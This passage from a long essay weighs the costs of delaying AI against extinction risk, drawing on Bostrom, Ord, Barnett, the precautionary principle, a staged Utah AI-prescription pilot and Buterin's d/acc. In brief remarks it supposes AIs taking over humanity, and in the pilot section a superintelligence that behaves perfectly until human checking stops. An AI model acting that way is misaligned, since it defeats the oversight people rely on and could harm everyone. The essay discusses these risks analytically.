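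Bostrom argues that reducing the risk of extinction does far more good than speeding up technology, even though these figures seem to make speed better than almost any other good deed. A delay shortens the settled era only slightly, while extinction prevents it entirely. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the settled era lasted one billion years, it would contain 10^30 lives by the cautious estimate. A year's delay would lose 10^21 of them, or one in a billion. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 10^28 lives on average, as many as a delay of 10 million years would lose.

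More generally, cutting the risk of extinction by Δ*p* justifies a delay of up to Δ*p* × *T* years, where *T* is the length of the settled era. The number of people around each star cancels out, so the result is the same if those people are simulated. Even if Anthropic's six-week pause delayed the settlement of space by six weeks, it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by one chance in eight billion.

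Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should "Minimize existential risk!" instead of hurrying. He agrees with accelerationists that delay wastes an enormous amount of value, but the same reasoning puts safety first for anyone who counts future lives equally. Many later writers have forgotten the half of his argument about delay. According to the online reference entry *Astronomical waste*, they typically use Bostrom's title to mean the loss of the whole future.

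### Galaxies slipping out of reach

The philosopher Toby Ord has since made a similar calculation with modern cosmology. The expansion of space is carrying distant galaxies away so fast that even light sent from Earth today will never reach most of the ones we can see. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach and that three of them move out of reach each year.

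Each year of delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. At this rate, losing 1 percent takes 50 million years, so cutting risk by one percentage point is worth a delay five times as long as Bostrom estimated. Ord (2020) therefore rejects "a grand strategy of haste" in *The Precipice*. These figures assume that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, as most cosmologists expect, though this isn't certain.

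The case for patience holds even on Verdon's own measure, the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by energy use. Ord adds a level to the scale for a civilization that captures the light of every galaxy it could ever reach. Waiting a year lowers the energy such a civilization could capture by one part in five billion, so someone who cared only about energy should still wait if doing so made civilization even slightly more likely to attain that level.

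Delay would do more harm if humanity had to compete for resources. The philosopher William MacAskill calculates that if humanity will meet expanding alien civilizations in about a billion years, each year of delay gives them roughly a millionth of the available resources. Cutting risk by one percentage point would then justify only 10,000 years of delay, which is still far longer than any pause proposed for AI.

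### Discounting and later dangers

The argument is much more sensitive to a discount rate. At a rate of *r* a year, postponing a long stream of benefits by one year reduces its value by about *r*, so a one-percentage-point cut in risk justifies a delay of about 0.01/*r* years. At 3 percent, that is four months instead of 10 million years. The same cut justifies a five-year delay only if the rate is below about 0.2 percent. Bostrom and Ord would answer that a person's happiness matters just as much if they live later, which is also Cowen's view.

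The argument also depends on humanity being fairly safe once it gets through the present danger. The philosopher David Thorstad points out that if the risk stays high, preventing one catastrophe achieves much less, because another will probably follow soon. If the risk of extinction were 20 percent in every century, humanity could expect to last only about another 500 years, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would add about five years. So anyone who uses Bostrom's argument to defend a long delay has to think that the risk from AI is high now and that almost all later risks will be low.

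That combination is possible, because people spread across many star systems would be hard to kill all at once, and a well-designed superintelligence might prevent later disasters. But accelerationists can also use the second point, since it is a reason to want superintelligence soon.

### Skipping a year of history

In Bostrom's comparison, faster progress is good but less important than safety. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research institute Forethought, Ord asks whether it is good at all. He graphs how well humanity is doing each year, so the area under the curve is the total value of the future. If all progress, including political and moral progress, happened a year sooner, the whole curve would move a year to the left.

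The effect of a delay depends on whether it also postpones the end of humanity. Suppose humanity has only five years left, and each year is better than the one before.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress on schedule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| A year sooner, same end | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| A year sooner, end also a year sooner | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 14 |

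If an asteroid is going to kill everyone on a fixed date, faster progress replaces an early year worth 1 with a later year worth 6. But if people are going to destroy themselves soon after inventing a terrible weapon, faster progress brings the weapon sooner, so they lose a year worth 1 and gain nothing. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better.

The general result appears in Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the chapter behind the essay. Bringing progress forward by δ years changes the total value of the future by about

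(*v*_end − *v*_now) × δ if the end stays fixed

−*v*_now × δ if the end moves too

where *v* is the value of a year. Neither formula includes the length of the future. A future that lasts twice as long makes survival twice as valuable, but it doesn't make a year's head start any more valuable unless the final years are also better. In a typical future of a million years, Ord finds that a one-year advance is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near-term risks.

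Ord argues that the long record of progress improving people's lives can't settle whether progress is good overall, because it doesn't show what will end humanity. He doesn't conclude that progress is bad, and he describes a condition under which speeding it up would be worthwhile. If the final years would be ten times as good as the present ones, there only needs to be more than a 10 percent chance that the end date is fixed.

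The result depends on the present year being good overall. A reader of the essay replied that factory farming may cause so much suffering that the world is currently worse than nothing, in which case skipping a year would be an improvement. Ord granted that this could be right, but noted that this argument is very different from the usual case for progress.

Some dangers also build up with time rather than arriving with a particular invention. Suppose that each year there is a 0.1 percent chance of a nuclear war from which humanity never recovers, and that superintelligence would remove this danger. A five-year delay would then add half a percentage point of risk, cancelling half the benefit of lowering the risk from AI by one percentage point. Natural disasters give much less reason to hurry. Ord puts the natural risk of extinction below 1 in 1,000 per century, so a five-year delay adds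 at most 0.005 percentage points.

Another reader argued that a society that stops advancing soon declines and becomes easier to destroy. This is a good reason to avoid stagnation, and Ord agrees that his own argument doesn't undermine it. But it is a weak reason to fear a five-year delay in one technology.

Faster AI also wouldn't speed up all kinds of progress equally. It might bring new weapons five years sooner and wiser governments only one year sooner. The reverse could happen if AI were especially good at defending against weapons. Ord suggests speeding up the kinds of progress that make people safer and perhaps delaying some of the others.

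MacAskill raised a stranger possibility in his comments on the chapter. If the value of each year grew exponentially forever, a head start would make every later year better by the same percentage. At 2 percent growth, arriving a year early would be worth more than cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point. He dislikes this argument because it relies on a tiny probability of an enormous payoff. Such growth is hard to believe, since after 10,000 years a single year would have to be about 10^86 times as valuable as this one, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

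### If machines inherit the universe

Barnett accepts much of Bostrom's reasoning about asteroids but doesn't think it applies to AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave nobody to settle the galaxy, whereas AIs that did so would still be there and could build a civilization and spread through space themselves. If those AIs could live good lives, a utilitarian who doesn't care what minds are made of would count the loss as much smaller than Bostrom's figures imply.

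He therefore argues that the standard case for delaying AI, though it sounds utilitarian, relies on a preference for the human species. He compares replacement by AI to each generation dying and leaving the world to the next. He thinks it would be terrible if the eight billion people alive now were killed, but he would weigh that danger against the lives that faster medicine could save and leave out the 10^30 lives that might come later.

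Barnett admits that a utilitarian could defend delay in other ways, for example by arguing that AIs would feel nothing or would cause great suffering, but he finds that people rarely make these arguments in detail. MacAskill raised related worries in his comments on Ord's chapter, writing that future AIs might want something valueless and that an AI whose goals involved a lot of suffering would be much worse.

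One commenter told Barnett that he had given no evidence for a very strong claim, that an AI civilization would be about as valuable as a human one. Barnett replied that the uncertainty is symmetric, because the AIs might also do better than humans. Another commenter answered that our children share our genes and culture, so their values resemble ours far more than an AI's would. Barnett pointed out that people will train these AIs on human data.

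That is some reason for hope, but an AI can learn what people value without valuing it. The way the AIs took over would also be evidence about them, since machines willing to kill eight billion people to get what they wanted might not care much about anyone's welfare, including one another's. Barnett could fairly answer that human conquerors have done terrible things and still founded societies whose later members lived well.

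Ord's curve can't settle this dispute, because he sets it to zero once humanity is gone. He explained in the discussion *Existential risk, and an alternative framework* that he wants to measure only the value people affect through their choices, and that ending the curve at extinction keeps the analysis simple. But building AIs that outlive us would be one of our choices, so what they did afterward should arguably count.

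Barnett's objection also depends on the two civilizations being almost exactly equal in value. If an AI civilization would be 90 percent as good as a human one, then by Bostrom's figures, cutting the risk of replacement by one percentage point is still worth a delay of a million years. The same cut would be worth a five-year delay unless the AI civilization were at most one part in two million worse. If the AI civilization would be better than ours, the same calculation favors letting the AIs take over. Barnett can say that the expected difference is zero because nobody has any evidence, but then a little evidence about whether machines can be happy would outweigh every cure that AI might bring, which is a good reason to be suspicious of the whole calculation.

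### Predicting the next billion years

In January 2026 Barnett made this suspicion his main argument. He wrote that almost nobody would support a devastating war because of calculated benefits over the next billion years. Experts can't even agree on what a housing policy will do in 20 or 30 years. So he gives most weight to the effects he thinks he can predict, such as better medicine and greater prosperity for billions of people.

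The long-term effects of extinction are in one respect easier to predict than those of housing policy. Ord points out that extinction could happen soon, would be permanent, and could be prevented if people acted together. If humanity died out now, we can be sure there would be no human descendants in a billion years. This is a convincing answer to doubts about predicting the far future when the threat is an asteroid, but a weaker one when it is AI, because nobody can predict what a civilization of machines would do.

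Barnett would accept some delays. He thinks waiting one year to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points would clearly be worthwhile, but waiting ten years to cut it by one point would not. He puts the death toll of the ten-year wait at nearly a billion, which is a bit high given his earlier estimate of 680 million for a decade.

He also doubts that waiting would make AI safer. Planes, elevators and anesthesia became safe because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. He believes AI is improving in the same way, and he sees no evidence that the good behavior of current models is an act. He argues that anyone who claims a delay helps the distant future would have to show that it permanently improves the outcome instead of postponing the same transition to machine control.

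A commenter agreed that people adapt to technology by using it, but observed that adapting is harder when everything changes quickly. Barnett's argument may therefore support a gradual pace better than an accelerated one. It also works only for accidents that leave someone alive to learn from them, such as plane crashes, which engineers who were not on board could investigate.

When another commenter raised the separability objection, Barnett replied that medicine depends on the rest of the economy. Spending more on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because no industry could supply the liquid helium they needed. He expects general AI to help most because it could do almost anything, which is also why people fear it. This is plausible, but an AI also needs the right goals, and safety researchers want the extra time to work on those.

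### A five-year delay

Suppose that delaying AI by five years would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point and postpone all of AI's benefits by five years. At 62 million deaths a year, 310 million people would die during the delay. The lower risk would save, on average, 80 million of the eight billion people alive today. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on whose lives count and on what AI would do for them.

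| Who counts, and what happens | Lost through delay | Saved by lower risk | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now; AI averts a fifth of deaths and adds ten years to each life it saves | 620 million years of life | 3.2 billion years of life | Delay |
| People alive now; AI reverses aging and people live another 1,400 years | 430 billion years of life | 110 billion years of life | Go ahead |
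| Future people too; humanity lasts a billion years | 5 × 10^21 lives | 10^28 lives | Delay |
| Future people too; every century has a 20 percent risk of extinction | About 5 years of the future | About 5 years of the future | Neither |
| All future minds; AIs that replaced us would be exactly as good | 5 × 10^21 lives | 80 million lives | Go ahead |

The last row shows how much depends on Barnett's point about replacement. If AIs would use the stars as well as people would, a takeover no longer threatens the astronomical future, and Bostrom's original reason to hurry applies again. Barnett doesn't rely on this argument, because he distrusts such long-term forecasts.

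The result also depends on how much the delay reduces the risk. If it cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, people alive now would be better off without the delay even in the first row, because the lower risk would save only 320 million years of life. In the third row, the delay's benefits would still outweigh its harms by 200,000 to 1. If the delay didn't make AI any safer, as Barnett expects, going ahead without delay would be better in every row.

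## How precautionary approaches count differently

Whether a five-year delay to AI is worthwhile depends largely on how much safer the delay would make it, which nobody knows. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for such decisions. The rules allow or require protective action before anyone has proved that an activity is harmful. Andreessen names the principle as an enemy in his manifesto. Some versions are mild enough that he could accept them, while others would have stopped almost any invention.

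### From Rio to Wingspread

The best-known mild version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, adopted at a United Nations summit in 1992. The declaration states that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. This rules out the argument that governments should do nothing until scientists have settled every question. It doesn't require bans, and it doesn't cover measures that cost more than they are worth.

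An accelerationist could even use the precautionary principle to argue for faster clinical trials. Nobody is certain that slow trials will keep AI's cures from dying patients, but under the principle, that uncertainty is no excuse for putting off cheap ways to speed up trials.

In January 1998, scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists met at the Wingspread conference center in Wisconsin and agreed on a stronger version of the precautionary principle. The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a risky activity instead of on the public. It also calls for decision makers to examine every alternative, including not going ahead. A document posted by CalEPA (2016), California's environmental agency, justifies shifting the burden on the grounds that the public has usually had to prove that a chemical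 is dangerous, while the company that sells it is presumed innocent.

Three years later, the Sierra Club's *We support the precautionary principle* (2001) went further. It requires proponents to prove the "harmlessness" of anything that potentially threatens health or the environment, which nobody could do even for a kitchen knife. It also repeats Rio's sentence about scientific certainty almost word for word but omits "cost-effective", so a tiny threat could justify an enormously expensive precaution.

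The Australian economist John Quiggin thinks the burden of proof is the central issue. Quiggin (2023) contrasts the precautionary principle with "move fast and break things", the view that people can deal with any harm afterward. He notes that most people want precaution for new medicines and hardly anyone wants it for new restaurant menus. A diner who dislikes the soup can order something else next time, but a bad drug can injure thousands of people before anyone notices. AI can both write menus and design medicines, so it makes little sense to apply one burden of proof to all its uses.

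### Did it begin with nuclear power?

Andreessen claims that people invented the precautionary principle to keep civilian nuclear power from spreading, and he considers this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. The principle's history doesn't support his account of its origin. Its English name translates *Vorsorgeprinzip*, a term from 1970s West German environmental policy, where officials applied it mainly to air pollution. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment's *Precautionary Principle* traces the idea further back, to the American conservationist Aldo Leopold in 1949 and the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill in 1965. The Rio and Wingspread statements came too late to stop nuclear power in America, where utilities had given up ordering reactors by the end of the 1970s.

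German law linked precaution to reactors early on, but this hardly supports Andreessen's argument. West Germany's Atomic Energy Act of 1959 required operators to take the necessary precautions (*Vorsorge*) against damage, but its first listed purpose was to promote nuclear energy. France put the precautionary principle into its constitution in 2005 and still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors.

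Andreessen has a much better case that excessive caution did damage. Slow Boring's *the techno optimists fallacy* criticizes techno-optimists but agrees with them that activists in the 1970s won rules so burdensome that nuclear power stopped making economic sense. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also hurt it. Utilities burned coal instead, and coal smoke kills people. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971, so more reactors would probably have prevented many more. Whether or not they called it precaution, regulators made a serious mistake if they worried about radiation from a new reactor but not about smoke from an old power station.

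### Choosing the least bad worst case

Some defenders of precaution rely on a rule from decision theory called maximin. Someone who follows it picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a farmer can plant a hardy crop that earns $20,000 in any weather, or a delicate one that earns $100,000 in a normal year and nothing in a drought. Under maximin, the farmer should plant the hardy crop, even if a drought comes only once in a thousand years.

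That is too timid, and the economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1975 that people who followed maximin could never cross a street. In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet three conditions from John Rawls: people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could turn out unacceptably badly. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, which rules out disasters that are merely imaginable. The rule doesn't apply to the farmer, who knows the odds of a drought and cares a lot about the extra $80,000.

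Superintelligence fits some of these conditions well. Informed people's estimates of the chance that it kills everyone range from below 1 percent to above 90 percent, which is close to having no reliable probability, and extinction is about as unacceptable as an outcome can be. But many people care very much about what they could gain. A woman with terminal cancer can't be content with the safe option, because she will die if it is chosen. The worst outcome for her is death whether or not anyone launches superintelligence, so maximin gives her no selfish reason to want a delay.

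For humanity as a whole, the worst outcome of a launch is extinction, and waiting looks much safer. So maximin doesn't settle the dispute between the person-affecting and impersonal views, because anyone using it must first decide whose worst case matters. The result also depends on which disasters seem realistic. Verdon, who fears a permanent world government more than a rogue AI, could use maximin to argue against any pause that required such a government.

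### A rule that forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to strong versions of the principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He thinks their flaw is a total lack of guidance rather than too much caution, because regulation carries risks too.

Under the Sierra Club's wording of the precautionary principle, the proponent of anything that potentially threatens human health should have to prove that it is harmless. Suppose a legislator proposes a law that would hold back a new cancer drug for two years of extra tests. Patients may die while they wait, so the legislator should have to prove that the law is harmless, which is impossible. The principle therefore forbids both the drug and the law that would delay it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because new dangers are vivid to them, while the dangers they already live with seem like part of nature.

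Accelerationists point to the patients who die during a delay, as critics of the FDA have done with drug lag, and ask why these deaths shouldn't count as a risk of regulating. In an online discussion of Andreessen's manifesto, one commenter quoted a more general form of this argument from Matt Ridley's *How Innovation Works*. Ridley complains that the European Union's version of the precautionary principle counts the hazards of an innovation but not its likely benefits, and doesn't let an innovator show that a product would replace something worse.

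The commenter also quoted the physicist David Deutsch, who uses the precautionary principle to argue for innovation in *The Beginning of Infinity*. He argues that past civilizations failed because they knew too little and were too poor to cope with surprises, so innovation would have been the safer policy for them. We can't be sure that we know enough either, so the same caution should lead us to innovate. This is a good reason to fear stagnation. But none of those civilizations could have wiped out the human species by inventing something, so we can learn little from them about technologies that could.

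Sunstein's objection also supports accelerationists less than they might like, because it applies to any rule based on only one set of risks. "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives" is such a rule unless someone also counts the lives that deceleration might save.

Defenders of precaution usually reply that they never meant the strong version and that protective measures should be proportionate to the danger. In a document of February 2, 2000, the European Commission asked officials to examine the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting, and to revise their measures as the science improved. Ballotpedia's *Precautionary principle* lists this document among the main formulations. Ridley is wrong about the text of the EU treaty he blames. The treaty leaves the principle undefined, and the same article requires environmental policy to take account of the "potential benefits and costs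 of action or lack of action".

He may still be right about the practice. Capitalism Magazine's *The Coward's Epistemology* (2026) accepts that the principle has a reasonable-sounding version but argues that regulators apply a much harsher one. Its example is Golden Rice, a crop genetically modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency, which blinds and kills children in poor countries. The magazine claims that India alone lost 1.4 million years of life annually because of delay. This appears to be a mistake, because Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman published the same figure in 2014 as the total for about a decade. Some of the delay came from technical problems, since the first version of the rice contained too little of the nutrient. But even a tenth of the magazine's figure is an awful loss, and nobody has shown that the rice would have harmed anyone.

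The other common reply is that irreversible harm deserves special treatment. Sunstein largely agrees. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he accepts that maximin can be reasonable when the worst case is catastrophic, nobody can assign probabilities, and avoiding the danger doesn't require giving up too much. But irreversibility alone doesn't set extinction apart, because every death is irreversible, including the death of a patient waiting for a drug. Extinction is different because it leaves nobody to correct the mistake. If a regulator delays a good drug for two years and then realizes the error, it can't bring back the patients who died, but everyone who falls ill afterward can have the drug.

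### The two accountings side by side

A strong precautionary rule and an accelerationist rule are close to mirror images.

| | Strong precaution | Accelerationism |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The world without the new technology, so any injury from it is a loss | The world with the technology, so any delay is a loss |
| Burden of proof | The developer must show that it is safe | The regulator must show that it is dangerous |
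| Worse error | Releasing something harmful | Holding back something useful |
| Unproven benefits | Count for little | Count as lives saved |
| Unproven harms | Justify action | Count as speculation |
| Undoing a mistake | A delay can end, but some harm is permanent | People can fix a bad product, but nobody can revive a patient |

The choice of baseline mostly changes how people describe the facts. In the earlier example, releasing a medical AI early would save 1,000 patients and kill 300. A precautionary regulator and an accelerationist agree on these numbers, but the regulator sees 300 victims of the AI and the accelerationist sees 1,000 victims of the regulator. Picking a baseline doesn't settle whether causing a death is worse than allowing one.

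The right burden of proof depends on how bad the worst products are, which is why most people accept a heavy one for drugs and none for soup. Suppose companies want to release 100 products. Ninety are useful and would save 10 lives each, and ten are dangerous and would kill 50 people each. A strict rule that blocks every dangerous product but also half of the useful ones saves 450 lives. A lenient rule that allows every useful product and half of the dangerous ones is better, because it saves a net 650 lives (900 − 250). But if each dangerous product would kill 100 people, the lenient rule saves only 400 lives and the strict rule is better.

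Both sides are inconsistent about evidence. Someone who dismisses an AI catastrophe because nobody has seen one should dismiss a cure for aging for the same reason, and someone who wants to act on an unproven danger can't fairly ignore an unproven cure. The consistent approach is to estimate, however roughly, how likely each is and how large its effects would be.

Proof is an especially bad standard for superintelligence. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) gives several reasons why it is hard to produce a convincing, detailed account of how superintelligence could kill everyone. If a human can describe the method in advance, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence. A persuasive warning would also lead people to prevent the disaster, and anyone who knew a detailed method would hesitate to publish it. A regulator who had to prove the danger would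 therefore fail until it was too late. But developers also can't rule out a danger that nobody can describe, so a developer who had to prove safety might never succeed. So choosing who has to supply the proof amounts to deciding whether to build superintelligence.

### When waiting is worth paying for

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision can't be undone and people expect to learn more, it can be worth waiting even if going ahead looks good on average. Economists call the extra value of keeping the choice open "option value".

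A hypothetical AI that prescribes medicines has an 80 percent chance of working well and saving 100 lives a year, and a 20 percent chance of having a hidden flaw that kills 300 people a year. A country has to decide what to do with it for two years. In the table, a test or a year of use always reveals the flaw, unless nobody is looking for it.

| Choice in the first year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Average lives saved |
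|---|---|---|---|
| Release it, with no way to withdraw it | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Wait and test it | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Wait and learn nothing, then release it | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Release it, and withdraw it if it is flawed | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Give it to 5 percent of patients first | 1 | 80 | 81 |

An immediate release saves 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 lives in the first year on average. If nobody can withdraw the AI, perhaps because hospitals have dismissed the doctors it replaced, it saves another 20 on average in the second year, for a total of 40. Waiting for a test gives up the first year's 20 lives but avoids the flawed system in the second year, which raises that year's average to 80. The option value of waiting is therefore 80 − 40 = 40 lives.

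The benefit of waiting disappears if either condition fails. If nobody learns anything during the year, waiting only postpones the same risk, and the country ends up with 20 lives instead of 40. An imperfect test must catch the flaw more than a third of the time for waiting to beat immediate release. If the country can easily withdraw a bad system, immediate release is best as long as the chance of a flaw is below 25 percent. Above that, the first year does more harm than good on average, so it is better to test first.

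Much of the disagreement about pausing AI is over which row of this table applies. Barnett doubts that waiting makes AI safer and thinks we would learn nothing from a year's pause. People who fear extinction think a launch would be impossible to reverse. Bostrom's advice to pause after superintelligence exists but before people use it widely fits this reasoning, because he expects researchers to learn fastest then. A pause also has to keep the choice open, and it wouldn't if it became a permanent ban or if a less careful country launched in the meantime.

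### An AI that prescribes acne cream

Utah is now trying something close to the last row. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), patients fill out a questionnaire, scan their faces from five angles, and receive a treatment plan 10 to 15 minutes later. The service starts at $4.99 a month and is open only to adults with mild to moderate acne. The AI can choose only from skin treatments that people approved in advance, and it refers severe cases to a doctor.

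The pilot has three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 400, the AI prescribes alone and a physician reviews every case afterward. After that, physicians check only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the sampling as weekly, while ABC News, relying on the company's announcement, reports a 10 percent sample each month and a review of every side effect. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious harm to any patient, and written permission from the state. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

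Under a strong precautionary rule, Nolla would have to prove that the AI was harmless before any patient used it. The company says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations, but that doesn't prove it is harmless, and no amount of testing could. Doctors couldn't meet this standard either. Under an accelerationist rule, the company could offer the app to everyone at once, probably for more than acne, and fix problems as patients reported them.

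Suppose a million people would sign up in the first year, and the AI has a flaw that leads to a harmful prescription for 1 patient in 50, such as overlooking signs of pregnancy and prescribing an acne cream that doctors avoid for pregnant women. If nobody caught the flaw all year, the accelerationist rule would lead to 20,000 harmful prescriptions. The precautionary rule would lead to none, but a million people would have to find a doctor or go without. With the stages, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one harmful prescription would turn up among the first 100 patients, and a physician could stop it before it reached anyone.

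The stages are much worse at finding rare problems. A flaw that harms 1 patient in 1,000 has a 61 percent chance of not appearing among the first 500. It would then harm about 1,000 people in a million, and physicians would have to notice it in a small sample or from complaints. That risk may be acceptable for acne cream, whose side effects are mostly mild. For an AI that prescribed blood thinners, a sensible regulator would ask for thousands of supervised patients instead of hundreds.

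The harm from the delay also depends on the medicine. The two supervised stages keep most patients waiting at least 12 weeks, during which they can still see a dermatologist. The same delay for an AI that saved 1,000 lives a year would lead to about 230 deaths. A regulator could reasonably demand a lot of evidence in the first case, where waiting does little harm, but should look for ways to run the stages faster in the second.

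Utah relies on liability as well as supervision. Nolla's agreement with the state bars the company from using its terms of service to escape responsibility for injuries and from implying that the state endorses its product (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the state can't waive questions raised by federal law, such as whether the app is a medical device that needs FDA review.

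Physicians have mixed feelings about such programs. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, quotes Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, who said that Utah, in an earlier program for renewing prescriptions, had in effect given a medical license to something that isn't human. He and other experts don't necessarily oppose the idea, but they want standards as rigorous as those for doctors. The stages resemble a doctor's training, in which a resident treats patients under supervision before working alone.

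Staged release works here because a mistake with one patient doesn't harm anyone else and the state can end the pilot. It would offer much less protection against a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Such an AI might understand the stages and behave perfectly until physicians stopped checking its work, and after its first serious mistake, people might have no further chance to correct it.

### More's proactionary principle

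In 2004 the transhumanist philosopher Max More proposed a "proactionary principle" to replace the precautionary principle. He considers people's freedom to innovate essential to humanity and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict it. In his view, before a government restricts a technology, it should estimate the harm the restriction would do, including the benefits people would miss. It should also judge risks by the available science instead of public alarm, treat natural dangers as seriously as man-made ones, and keep its measures in proportion to the danger.

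Most of More's advice is good, and it overlaps a great deal with the European Commission's guidance. Both require officials to consider a technology's benefits as well as its dangers. They differ mainly in what should happen when the evidence is unclear. A European official may restrict a chemical while scientists investigate, but More would let people keep using it.

More also wants proven threats to take priority over hypothetical ones. This is reasonable for everyday regulation, because officials have limited time and known pollutants are already killing people. But for advanced AI, it biases the comparison toward the benefits, because More counts the hypothetical benefits people would miss while ranking hypothetical harms below proven ones. Andreessen's accounting has the same bias and lacks More's advice about proportion.

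### Defense first

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wanted to change the direction of progress as well as its speed. In *My techno-optimism*, published a month after Andreessen's manifesto, Buterin (2023) agreed that technology could make the future far brighter than the present. But he argued that some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and that the pursuit of profit won't find them automatically. He called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" stands mainly for "defensive", but also for "decentralized" and "democratic". He wanted people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect themselves, such as those for cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and more secure software.

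The order in which inventions arrive can matter more than their dates. Nielsen's example is a missile shield, which does far more good if it comes before many countries have long-range missiles than if it comes afterward. Suppose AI that can design dangerous viruses arrives in 2030, and vaccines that can stop a new virus within weeks arrive in 2032. The world would then be exposed for two years. A government could close this gap by delaying the AI, but that would also delay the AI's cures. Or it could spend enough on vaccines to have them by 2030. Where this second approach, d/acc, works, it reduces the danger without delaying AI's benefits, so accelerationists have no reason to object to it.

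Favoring defensive technology doesn't always work. Software that finds security flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions with which a small group could cause a catastrophe, and he thinks some of them might have no defense at all. In such cases the only protection is not to develop the technology. Buterin accepted part of this in January 2025, when he warned that the world might fall into an "irreversible trap" and, as Bitcoinist reported, added liability and regulation to his plan. If those weren't enough, he was willing to consider a way for international bodies to cut the world's available computing power by 90 percent or more for a year or two, much longer than the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter.

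Buterin's latest statement, *Contra Scott on SURA* (November 28, 2026), responds to the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander defends what he calls Plan C, in which the most safety-minded companies build powerful AI as fast as they can and then use their lead over less careful rivals to make it safe. Buterin objects that this is functionally the same as a much cruder plan for one country to dominate the rest, because both assume that powerful AI is dangerous but we are the good guys, so we should hurry. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he adds that if several companies followed Plan C, each might see the others as the danger, and they would end up in an arms race. He prefers models that anyone can use, defenses spread among many groups, and oversight that crosses borders.

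*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that he would prefer a pause that everyone agreed to, including governments. Failing that, he would like the most careful companies to agree to pause among themselves. He supports racing only if both attempts fail. That makes Plan C more defensible than Buterin's comparison suggests, although a company that expects the talks to fail has a reason to start racing early.

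Buterin's preference for open models conflicts with keeping choices open. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. He could answer that a few companies and officials with sole control of superintelligence might be just as hard to remove. A sensible compromise would be to publish a powerful model only after defenders have used it to fix the weaknesses it can find.

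## Judging politicians and laws by speed

Accelerationists also use the cost of delay to decide which laws and politicians to support. Their test has three steps:

1. Predict how much a law or candidate would speed up or slow down AI.
2. Estimate how much sooner or later discoveries would reach people as a result.
3. Support whatever brings discoveries sooner, whichever party proposes it.

Suppose a candidate for Congress favors a law that would delay AI and its medical benefits by 60 days, and electing the candidate makes the law 1 percentage point more likely to pass. Suppose also that there is a 50 percent chance that AI will ever deliver those benefits, and that if it does, it will avert a fifth of the world's 170,000 daily deaths. Electing the candidate then leads to 60 × 0.01 × 170,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10,200 deaths on average. Hardly anything else one member of Congress does could matter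 as much, so someone who believes these numbers has good reason to ignore the candidate's views on taxes or abortion.

But if the law would also cut the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, electing the candidate would save 0.01 × 0.001 × 8 billion = 80,000 lives on average. The speed test omits these lives because it measures only the effect on discoveries.

### Backing either party

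Andreessen's manifesto lists enemies, which he says are bad ideas rather than bad people. They include central planning, bureaucracy, "tech ethics", "existential risk" and the precautionary principle, but also monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. So an accelerationist who follows the list should sometimes oppose AI companies.

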